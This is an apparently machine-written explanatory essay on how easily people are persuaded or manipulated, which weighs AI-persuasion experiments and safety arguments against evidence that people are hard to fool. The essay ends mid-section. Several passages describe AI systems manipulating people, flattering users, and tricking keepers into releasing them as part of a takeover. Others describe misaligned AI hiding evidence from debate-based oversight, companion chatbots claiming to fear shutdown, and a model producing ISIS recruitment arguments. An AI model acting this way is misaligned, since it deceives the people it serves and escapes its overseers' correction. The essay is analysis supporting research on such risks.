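# How easily people can be manipulated by a strong persuader, and why they support unpleasant politicians and companies

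## What persuasion and manipulation are, and how their effects are measured

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, instead of giving them reasons they can weigh. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have long studied both, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have joined them now that chatbots can change people's minds. How worrying that is depends partly on how easily people are led. Millions of people support leaders whose conduct they deplore, which may suggest that people are easily led.

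In a Pew Research Center poll from January 2026, reported in Zeale's *Catholics opinions of Trump policies relatively unchanged by first year in office*, 52% of white Catholics in the United States said Donald Trump was handling the presidency well, while 34% said he acted ethically in office. So at least 18% approved of his performance but did not say he acted ethically. White evangelicals showed the same split in 2020. They backed Trump at higher rates than any other religious group, yet Christianity Today's *White Christians* (2020) reported that only 15% of them thought "morally upstanding" described him very well, and fewer than a third liked his behaviour. Customers do something similar when they complain about their bank for years without moving their account.

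Some writers infer from human politics that if flawed people can gain such a hold over others, a more intelligent agent should be able to lead people anywhere. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, said in a May 2023 talk that AI systems much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them. MIT Sloan quoted him as saying that with this skill, "you can invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself". *slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that because Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte took over whole nations, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could do it too, through human proxies.

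The inference assumes that the followers were led, but that is only one of three possible answers to the puzzle. People may be easily led, in which case a strong persuader (a human or artificial agent that moves people more than skilled human persuaders do) could exploit them at scale. People may instead be hard to fool, because they check what others tell them using what the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier calls open vigilance. Or people who support unpleasant leaders and companies may mostly choose knowingly, seeing the faults but deciding that something else matters more. Telling these apart requires identifying what kind of influence is at work and what exactly has changed in the person.

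### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and bargaining

Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and bargaining can all influence a woman choosing a used car. If a friend shows her the repair records for the model and she decides against it, he has persuaded her. If the dealer gets her to sign by falsely saying that another buyer is on the way, he has manipulated her. If her father says he will stop paying her rent unless she buys from his cousin, he is coercing her, and the threat works whatever she thinks of the cousin's cars. If the dealer adds a set of winter tyres to close the sale, he is bargaining, because the tyres make the purchase worth more to her without changing her opinion of the car.

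*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents influence one another, draws the same distinction between persuasion and coercion. A persuaded agent does what was asked because it has come to prefer that action, whereas a coercer uses threats and penalties. This distinction matters when explaining why people support unpleasant politicians. A man who votes for a candidate he finds repellent in return for a tax cut has made a bargain and may not have been fooled.

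Writers disagree about how broadly to define "persuasion". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as any influence that aims to change a belief or an action. Under this definition, manipulation is the harmful part of persuasion, and "rational persuasion" is the part that relies on evidence and open aims. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), uses the word only for offering reasons that people can inspect and reject, and contrasts this with manipulation. The broad definition suits the experiments better, since a change in someone's answers does not by itself show how the persuader caused it.

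Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups. The first holds that manipulation bypasses the target's reason, typically by staying hidden. This fits subliminal advertising, if it worked the way people imagine, but not a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. If the account is widened to include every influence that is not rational, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking, which hardly seem manipulative. The second group treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator induces a false belief, an unwarranted emotion, or too much attention to something that matters little. Iago does all three to Othello, but this account doesn't cover nagging or peer pressure. The third group describes manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, which includes nagging but leaves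 out pure misdirection.

Manipulation could be defined as trickery or pressure, but that leaves unexplained what the two have in common. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on manipulation, suggests that no definition may be adequate. The working definition given at the start draws on bypassing and trickery. Under it, open pressure such as nagging counts as mild coercion, because it works by making refusal unpleasant. Some cases remain hard to classify, such as a campaign leaflet that is accurate in every line but omits half the record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence.

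Whether an attempt is manipulative is also a separate question from whether it works, so the size of a measured effect does not show whether the persuader tried to manipulate anyone. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues ran, an AI model told to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear, used at least one in 30.3% of its replies. A version with the same covert goal but no such instructions did so in 8.8%. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably in how often they changed participants' views.

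### Belief, attitude, intention and action

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a minister took a bribe. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) defines an attitude as an overall evaluation, such as that he is a bad minister. An intention is a decision to act, such as to vote against him, and the action is the vote itself. A persuader can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. A voter may believe the minister took a bribe but think all ministers do, and so think no worse of him. She may despise him but still prefer him to his rival, or decide to vote against him but then stay at home because it is raining.

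Effects on behaviour tend to be smaller than effects on intentions. The most comprehensive pooled analysis of intentions that Conner and Norman review covers 47 experiments, all of which had succeeded in changing what people intended to do. On average, they changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average; by a common convention in psychology, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) Experiments that changed intentions more also changed behaviour more, so the two are linked, but loosely. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, another pooled analysis, put the gap for exercise at 48%, and it came from people who meant to exercise but did not.

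Persuasion can also change what people do without changing their opinions much. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions, and compared 15 versions of the conversation. How much a version raised support for a petition was almost unrelated to how much it raised signing (the correlation was 0.05). A second trial with eight versions gave a similar result, though with so few versions, both trials could have missed a moderate link. The lack of a strong link is easier to believe because opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who already did. Similarly, party workers can change an election result without changing anyone's mind by driving sympathisers to the polling station.

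### Reasoning, loyalty and cues

Three more terms describe what people bring to a message before any persuader speaks. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the one the evidence best supports. A football supporter does this when he studies the replay until he is certain his team committed no foul. Partisan loyalty is attachment to a party as a group one belongs to, beyond agreement with its policies. A party cue is information about where a party or its leader stands, which supporters may follow. For example, a voter with no view on fishing quotas might decide she wants them lower after hearing that her party does.

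Party loyalty also affects the measurements. A president's job approval now reflects the respondent's party more than the president's performance, according to FiftyPlusOne's *"Soft" measures of Trump's popularity are eroding among Republicans*. Most Republicans will not tell a pollster that they disapprove of Trump, but they express doubts when asked other questions. The share of Republicans who called him "effective" fell from 80% in December to 68% in the April 2026 poll. If this interpretation is right, some of the approval that unpleasant politicians receive expresses party membership more than admiration.

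### How researchers measure influence

People who watch a party's broadcasts probably liked the party already, so the fact that they like it more than non-viewers do does not show that the broadcasts persuaded them. Researchers therefore use random assignment, letting chance decide who receives a message and who goes into a control group that does not. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in the message, so the gap between them afterwards is its average effect. Researchers cannot directly observe susceptibility, meaning how far a given attempt moves a given person compared with no attempt, because nobody can both hear an argument and not hear it.

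The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed the usual sequence for measuring persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral, non-political topic, so that merely having a conversation could not explain the result.

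Two studies can report different effects for equally persuasive messages if they use different control groups. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards slanted towards one side, so their figures measure the effect of a conversation with an AI beyond that of one-sided reading. The same conversation might well appear more powerful if the control group had a chat about nothing in particular instead.

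Both of these are survey experiments, in which researchers pay people for their time and attention. A field experiment is a randomised trial in people's ordinary lives. For example, a campaign might randomly choose which streets its canvassers visit, then compare turnout between those streets and the rest. The measured effect includes the many residents who are out or shut the door. Surveys are better for recording what people think straight after an argument, and field experiments are better for showing what a campaign would achieve in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that their long text conversations would be difficult to reproduce outside a paid survey.

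The size of a measured effect also depends on when it is measured. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals again. Among them, the effect of the AI persuaders had decayed from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The remaining effect is evidence against the common suspicion that participants simply tell researchers what they seem to want to hear, since that kind of politeness should not last for months. The decay also means that an effect measured at the end of a session can be a poor predictor of opinion at an election the following year.

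The meaning of a percentage point depends on what a study measures. On a 0 to 100 agreement scale, an effect of 10 percentage points means that the average rating rose by 10, not that 10% of people were converted. When the outcome is signing a petition, it means ten more signatures for every hundred people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, each participant could give away up to £1, so a percentage point was a penny per person. Studies that use different scales often report effects in standard deviations instead, which allows a rough comparison.

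An invented example shows how much an average can mislead. Ten voters rate a plan for a toll bridge, and any rating above 50 counts as support. They then hear a speech in favour of the plan and rate it again. The average rating in a similar group that hears no speech stays at 42.

| Voter | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 45 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 42 |
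| After | 15 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 52 |

The speech moved the average rating by 10 points, across the midpoint from opposition to support, but only one voter, F, changed sides. A to E still oppose the bridge, a little less firmly, and G to J supported it all along. The ratings before the speech had a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the shift is about a third of a standard deviation, between small and medium by the convention. Simon illustrates a ten-point shift with a drinker who enters a bar mildly against beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

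If all ten voters had started between 41 and 49, the same ten-point move would have converted all of them. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count flips, where someone crosses the midpoint to the persuader's side, separately from strengthening, where someone neutral or already on that side moves further in that direction. Real opinions can lie closer to the middle than in the bridge example. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI. This raw share includes anyone who would have switched sides after a chat about something else.

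## The case that a strong persuader could exploit people at scale

Writers who fear a strong persuader begin from ordinary habits, such as trusting experts and siding with one's own party, and conclude that software could turn those habits against the people who have them. None of them sets out every step, but put together from several of them the argument runs:

1. People defer to those who seem to have authority.
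2. People protect beliefs that are tied to their group.
3. People follow leaders whatever the leaders' character.
4. Communication alone can trigger these habits, without money, weapons or office.
5. An artificial persuader can trigger them more cheaply, more patiently and in more people at once than any human can.
6. Therefore an artificial persuader could gain money, votes or obedience from people against their interests.

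The usual evidence for deference is the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which many volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. The LessWrong essay uses dictators as evidence that people follow bad leaders. Telephone fraud suggests that words alone can make people defer, since some people read their passcodes to a caller who has no authority but claims to be from their bank's security team.

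The argument depends heavily on the premise about cost, because cost separates an AI from the demagogues and salesmen people already live with. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) points out that the cost of producing persuasive messages helps determine when, where and how persuasion happens. A party cannot afford to give every undecided voter an hour with its best talker, so it sends a leaflet, but an AI could talk to each of them for an hour. An AI's speed seems to matter too, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that its lead over elite debaters disappeared when they limited it to a human pace and length.

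The premises partly conflict, because someone who protects his group's beliefs is hard for an outsider to persuade. The persuader therefore has to pass for a member of the group, and even then it may only be able to persuade him of what he was already inclined to believe. The habits in the list do not guarantee that it could also get him to act against the group or himself.

### From Bostrom to Altman

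The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known early version of this case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he listed six "superpowers" that could matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. Social manipulation was one, alongside hacking, strategy, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. The AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wanted. An AI without social skills might develop them if it were good enough at AI research.

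Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so an AI that beats every human debater could still fall far short. He also expected an AI to find ways of tricking its keepers into releasing it because, as Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reported his view, human beings "are not secure systems". But he defined the ability by what an AI could do with it, which leaves open whether people are pliable enough for anything to have it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading group quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power, suggesting that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

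In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), a LessWrong post also carried by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo asked what could happen well before any such machine existed. He described software that tests which messages work on whom, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots that talk to the target, and "coaches" that tell a human user what to say next. He also included drugs that make people suggestible and inputs that hijack other AIs, though he presumed such inputs would not work on humans. Most of these tools already existed in weak form, and he saw no reason stronger versions had to wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.

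He expected them to improve mainly because of the data they could learn from. Some persuasive strategies work only in exactly the right version on the right person, and no human has enough conversations to find that version by trial and error, but a system that learns from millions of conversations might. He imagined one that had learned which challenge flusters a given type of person, when to back off and change the subject, and how much more likely the person then is to agree a week later. He thought even a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be "a big deal".

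Kokotajlo labelled the post speculation, and he expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too. He feared that a few ideologies would grow stronger and harder to leave, since the larger ones would have more money and data to build better persuasion tools. He did not think AI propaganda was likely to drive the world insane. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He listed *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier's book arguing that people are hard to fool, among the things he would read if he investigated further.

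Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, is much more exact. It describes three kinds of AI and what each would have to achieve with roughly half its users. It also estimates the chance that about $100 million of effort, on top of general progress in AI, could produce each kind at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods.

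| Kind of AI | What it would have to achieve | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | People trust it above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, people are attached to it, and it affects their opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | People seek its advice on matters they cannot check, and let it filter the information they receive | 30% |

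Barnes called these "very made-up numbers", but the reasoning behind them is easier to assess. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay people to hold 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI and report their opinions afterwards, giving the AI a great deal of practice. But she also noted that evolution should have left people with few easily exploited weaknesses, that the CIA's MKUltra programme had sought extreme methods of manipulation without much success, and that political canvassing seemed to achieve little. Only about 5% of Americans had switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

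Barnes answered that a shortage of personal attention had always limited persuasion. A canvasser gets only a few minutes with someone whose spouse has had years. Most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded quickly, but she argued that a persuader doesn't need to convince people permanently if it earns enough trust that they come back before the effect wears off. This argument works well for an assistant that people use every morning, but poorly for an unfamiliar chatbot they use once. Even so, she judged the threat to be perhaps ten times smaller than that from standard alignment failures.

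Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, brought the idea to a far larger audience in October 2023, when he wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure* noted that he did not say what those outcomes might be. He also gave no date and no measure of persuasion.

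He was more specific two years later in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He worried about a model that talks to the whole world, learns from those conversations, and "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that as a professor he found people "pretty hard to persuade". Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. Neither offered evidence, and their disagreement is much like the one between Barnes's argument and the objections she listed.

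### How an AI might get past people's guard

These accounts explain a good deal about data and cost but less about why an adult who distrusts salesmen would be less wary of a machine. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) proposes an explanation. It starts from the theory of Dan Sperber and colleagues that people check a message for reasons to doubt it as they take it in. They look for hesitation, a motive to mislead, or a poor record. If they find no reason for doubt, they provisionally accept the message, since checking everything would take too much effort.

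In humans, the signs of a reliable source are informative because they take effort. A solicitor who can talk fluently about boundary disputes has usually studied them, and a friend who spends the evening on your problem probably cares about you. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces the same fluency and attention with almost no effort, whether its answer is right or wrong. Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals". The chatbot really is fluent and helpful, so there is no pretence to detect, but neither trait shows whether it is reliable.

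People learnt to discount advertisements because anyone can boast and the advertiser plainly wants a sale. But a chatbot's prose looks as though it took effort, and the chatbot has no visible stake in the answer. In Maynard's account, two other things make this worse. Users ask chatbots whether an argument is sound or a source trustworthy, so they hand over the checking too. Companies also train chatbots on human ratings, and raters sometimes prefer well-written flattery to a correct answer. The resulting flattery lacks the signs of calculation that expose a human flatterer.

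Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more exposed than others because they use AI more, trust themselves to notice errors, and are good at finding reasons for whatever they have come to believe. He says nobody has tested this, and he calls the evidence for the whole hypothesis suggestive.

Maynard's own exceptions limit how far his argument supports the case for exploitation. He expects people to become wary again when someone warns them that the AI may mislead them, when they know the stakes are high, when they know the subject well, or when they compare the AI with other sources. Barnes's highly competent persuader has to win people over despite such a warning. Much human suspicion is also learnt, so people might learn to distrust fluent machines as they learnt to distrust advertisements, provided they find out when the machines are wrong. Maynard does not address deliberate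 manipulation, and his mechanism fits an assistant that people consult every day on small matters better than it fits a fraudster trying to take their savings.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a Cambridge paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, describes a harm that would affect even people who are never fooled. Its argument rests on two forecasts: that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training may leave it unreliable about the truth. If both come true, the paper argues, people will have less reason to trust any belief they reached through argument. Philosophers call this "undercutting defeat", a reason to stop relying on the grounds for a belief rather than a reason to think the belief false.

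Suppose a voter thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If human advocates can make a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, hearing a convincing case should raise her confidence from 50% to 80%. If an AI can make a convincing case for 99% of true claims and 95% of false ones, hearing one from the AI should raise her confidence only to 51%. She would be right to ignore the AI's arguments, but she would then lose the benefit of the good ones.

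The Cambridge paper also expects such systems to intensify motivated reasoning. A man who wants to believe that his drinking is harmless could ask an AI for an excellent argument that it is. These risks depend on AI being able to make false claims persuasive. Kokotajlo thought it improbable that truth would win if every side had equally good tools, because two decades of the internet had not obviously had that effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that even if misinformation fails to change people's views, AI persuasion could spoil otherwise valuable uses of AI for reasoning and fact-checking.

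### Who would do the exploiting

In this argument, the persuader could be serving the purposes of a person using the system, the company that controls it, or the system itself.

A malicious user might be a fraudster, a campaign manager or a recruiter for a violent group. Developers' safeguards against such users sometimes fail. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* introduces a test of whether AI models will attempt harmful persuasion. When the testers prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to persuade someone to join the terrorist group ISIS, it produced empathetic and coercive arguments. The test measures only whether a model attempts persuasion, so it does not show that anyone would have joined. Rival campaigns with equally good chatbots could also partly cancel each other out.

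A company doesn't need to get round the safeguards, since it sets them, and it can reach all its users at once. It might not even need a strong persuader. *Sophistry on steroids?* takes AI to be roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts, but still warns that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments" that public discussion draws on. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, companies facing regulation use companion chatbots to win public sympathy by convincing users that their companion is afraid of being shut down.

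The main check on a company is the risk of losing its users' trust. Altman told Cowen that if ChatGPT took payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one, the effect on its relationship with users would probably be "catastrophic". But this check works only if users notice, and a slight, constant tilt in political answers would be much harder to spot than a bad hotel.

Bostrom was concerned about a system pursuing its own ends, which also assumes that an AI could acquire goals its makers did not intend and act on them. The concern does not depend on whether a machine can mean to deceive. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) explains that AI deception can be defined broadly, by whether the system's outputs are false or lead people to false beliefs. Such a system would not have to lie much, either. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially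 absent mitigations* suggests that it could often highlight some evidence and ignore the rest, and that setting another AI to debate it might not expose the omissions.

Altman's scenario of accidental persuasion has no wrongdoer, so there would be no plot to uncover. It would also be hard to call exploitation, since nobody would be deliberately using it to gain money, votes or obedience.

### Which premises can be tested

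All five premises are empirical. Researchers can already test the three habits without AI, by changing who gives an order, showing partisans unwelcome facts, or following voters through a scandal. They can test whether communication alone is enough by randomly assigning messages and recording what people do afterwards. They can also compare AI systems with human persuaders on effect and cost per person.

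Researchers cannot yet measure a persuader much stronger than any that exists, so claims about Bostrom's social manipulation superpower are extrapolations. The conclusion that such a persuader could get people to act against their interests also depends on a judgement about what those interests are, which experiments alone cannot settle. Someone who seems to vote against their interests may have knowingly accepted a loss in exchange for something they wanted more.

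## The case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier argue that if people trusted as easily as the case for exploitation assumes, they would have stopped listening to one another long ago. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) proposed that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. Mercier, a co-author, later renamed the idea open vigilance, because the same mechanisms let people accept messages they would otherwise have to reject.

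### Why listeners should have evolved checks

The theory starts from work on animal signals by the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Mercier explained in a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If messages usually harmed listeners, listeners would evolve to ignore them, much as animals in dark caves can lose their sight.

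When we listen to other people, deception is a greater danger than honest error. Others are mistaken about as often as we are, but their interests differ from ours, so they may gain by misleading us. If listeners believed everything, speakers would take advantage of them until listening no longer benefited them. Yet humans rely on what others tell them far more than any other ape does, so they must have some way of sorting useful messages from harmful ones.

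Even enemies can communicate if a signal is hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. Lame or elderly gazelles can't do this, so the dogs can treat the jumping as proof that the animal would outrun them. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a person who points to help them find something. Mercier infers that our ancestors started out suspicious and came to accept more of what others told them as they got better at checking it.

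The argument is weaker than it seems, because listening can benefit people on average even if many individual messages harm them. These checks also evolved in conversations between people who mostly knew one another, long before television or chatbots. Mercier accepts that this mismatch causes mistakes, but he thinks people mostly err by rejecting true claims, such as that vaccines are safe.

### Three checks

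According to *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017), people check a message by comparing it with what they already believe, judging whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and assessing the arguments for it.

Listeners compare a claim with their existing beliefs while working out what the speaker means. Sperber and colleagues imagine someone who believes that Gil is a doctor and then hears from Lucy that he is 22. Understanding her remark brings to mind how long doctors train, so the listener notices the contradiction without deliberately checking for one. The listener must then doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. In other cases, people often compromise. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that when people estimate the length of the Nile and then hear someone else's figure, they move about a third of the way towards it on average. This check protects false beliefs as well as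 true ones.

Judging the source means asking what the speaker knows and what she wants. A friend who saw your cousin yesterday is a better guide to his health than one who last saw him in spring. You might trust your brother with your house keys but not when he is playing poker against you and advises you to fold. People also rely on cruder impressions. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants who saw a stranger's face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as people did with unlimited time (the correlation was 0.73). People evidently look for signs of trustworthiness straight away, but their judgments may not be accurate.

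Good arguments can change people's minds even when the claim conflicts with their beliefs and they have no special trust in the speaker. Suppose a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10p. If they are told that the bat alone would then cost £1.10, they can see that the answer must be 5p, whoever tells them. Mercier says that in experiments with such puzzles, people readily give up wrong answers they had felt sure of.

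This is why the theory predicts openness as well as resistance. Someone who couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones would be safest ignoring both, and being able to tell them apart makes it safe to listen. People should therefore change their views when they hear good reasons or a source they have grounds to trust, and otherwise change them little.

Mercier says that people who are too tired or distracted to check a claim tend to stop changing their minds, as the theory predicts. If people believed automatically and needed effort to doubt, exhaustion should make them easy to persuade. A well-known experiment by Richard Petty and colleagues (1976) gave a more mixed result. Distraction made strong arguments less persuasive but weak ones more persuasive, apparently because listeners had less chance to notice the flaws.

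### Odd beliefs and successful demagogues

Many people still profess beliefs that these checks should have stopped. Mercier's main answer is that people seldom act on such beliefs. He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold just as confidently but which have little effect on what they do. An employee who has seen her boss shredding documents is likely to keep quiet out of fear, whereas a man who believes that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 will say so in public, even though he thinks the agency is murderous and all-powerful.

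People check beliefs less carefully when being wrong does them little harm and professing the beliefs can bring benefits. An outrageous claim can prove someone's loyalty to a group by making him unwelcome everywhere else. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* proposes that some communication serves to align people with one another instead of informing them. A listener may then care more about whose side the speaker is on than about whether the claim is true.

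Other false beliefs spread without a skilled persuader. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that perhaps a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, including many that had never heard of Galen, the Roman-era physician to whose authority historians often trace it. He concludes that the idea of letting something bad out of a sick body is appealing in itself, and that physicians added their theories later.

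He similarly argues that successful demagogues mostly say what their audience already thinks. According to UnHerd, he found that Hitler's speeches and Nazi propaganda did not win most people over. He thinks Russian state media has mainly stopped outside reports from changing the views Russians already had about the invasion of Ukraine.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that setting aside beliefs people do not act on might be a bait-and-switch. Mercier conceded the point, agreeing that people are less vigilant about beliefs that hardly matter to them. This is a serious concession for politics, because one vote almost never decides an election. A voter therefore loses next to nothing by being wrong about tariffs, even if the whole country suffers when millions make the same mistake. A persuader seeking votes could target the beliefs that people check least.

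Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people who respond to minor cues are not necessarily gullible, but adds that manipulators can exploit this habit.

The theory also risks explaining any outcome. If people don't act on a false belief, Mercier can call it reflective, and if they do, he can say it was intuitively appealing. To his credit, he admits exceptions, such as the popularity of homeopathy in France, for which he has never found a good explanation.

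### Propaganda in Germany and Rwanda

Propaganda under violent regimes is a harder test, because people acted on it. Radio reception varied widely across Germany, so in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), the economist Maja Adena and colleagues estimated the signal strength in each area and compared it with voting.

While Germany was still a democracy, its government broadcast political news favourable to itself on the radio, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could receive these broadcasts. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the radio began broadcasting Nazi propaganda. By the election of 5 March, five weeks later, access to radio increased the Nazi vote instead.

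The researchers also studied antisemitic acts under the dictatorship, including ordinary citizens denouncing Jews to the authorities. Radio increased these acts most in places with a long history of antisemitism, measured partly by medieval pogroms. The broadcasts reduced them in places where antisemitism had historically been weak.

The second finding is roughly what Mercier's theory predicts, since listeners accepted the message where it fitted their existing beliefs and turned against it where it did not. The swing before the March election fits less well with his view that propaganda seldom achieves much. Nobody assigned radio reception at random, so the reliability of both results depends on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between places.

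A persuader can do great harm without changing anyone's mind if enough people already agree with it, so even the finding that supports Mercier is not very reassuring. The broadcasts may have created little new hatred, but they led people who already disliked Jews to act on that dislike. The chatbots that urged British adults to sign petitions also had most of their effect on people who already supported the cause.

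Nazi schooling is harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth analysed surveys from 1996 and 2006 covering about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. Germans who had grown up under the regime were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to give extreme answers across a series of questions about Jews. Old age cannot explain this, because Germans born before them were less antisemitic. The effect was largest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914, so prior attitudes mattered here too, but it lasted for at least half a century after the regime fell.

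The study cannot separate the effect of lessons from the effects of the Hitler Youth, films and radio, which all reached the same children. Nor does it show that children believe whatever adults tell them. Sperber and colleagues review experiments in which three-year-olds preferred informants who had been accurate before and who seemed kind. In one experiment, most three-year-olds believed what they had seen themselves, even when several adults in turn gave the same wrong answer.

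A German schoolchild in 1938 had few earlier beliefs about Jews to compare with an antisemitic lesson. She also had good reason to trust her teacher on most subjects, and she seldom heard anyone argue the other side. She could judge the lesson the way people normally judge what they are told and still reach the wrong conclusion.

This would be made worse by a weakness Mercier identifies, that people often don't notice when several sources are repeating the same original source, so they count one opinion many times. His example is beliefs passed down through generations, but a dictatorship that controls the school, the youth club and the radio could produce the same illusion deliberately.

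Adults in captivity seem to be much harder to convert. During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean captors starved and beat prisoners while making them study communism. Mercier recalled that two of them defected and said they had done so only to end the ill-treatment. In fact 21 American prisoners refused to go home at the end of the war, still fewer than 1% of those who survived. The comparison suggests that captives are most vulnerable when they have not yet formed their own beliefs.

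In Rwanda, the radio station RTLM encouraged Hutus to attack the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared reception with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for the killings. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, roughly 10% of the total. More of the militia violence came from participation spreading into neighbouring villages than from the direct effect of the broadcasts.

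Other researchers doubt that the radio did so much. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed convicted perpetrators and argued in 2007 that face-to-face recruitment mattered more than broadcasts for most of them. Gordon Danning (2018) challenged the later estimate, questioning whether a map of where people could receive a station can show what its broadcasts caused.

Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is evidence that communication can increase violence, but it is little help in judging whether the listeners were gullible. Even if the figure is right, the 51,000 people may not have come to believe anything new. RTLM also named targets and made it plain that the authorities approved of the killing, so it may have coordinated or emboldened them.

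### Lie detection and the habit of believing

People are generally poor at recognising lies, though they might be expected to do better if they were as vigilant as Mercier thinks. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled studies in which more than 24,000 people had judged whether someone was lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

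The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks people do not usually try to detect lies. According to his *Truth-Default Theory* (2014), they presume that others are honest and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a warning from a third person. This usually works well because most statements are honest. If 10 of every 100 statements were lies, someone as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's judges would classify about 60 of the 100 correctly. Someone who believed everything would classify 90 correctly but fall for all 10 lies.

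An older experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show that people automatically believe what they read. Participants read statements about the meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, participants tended to remember false statements as true.

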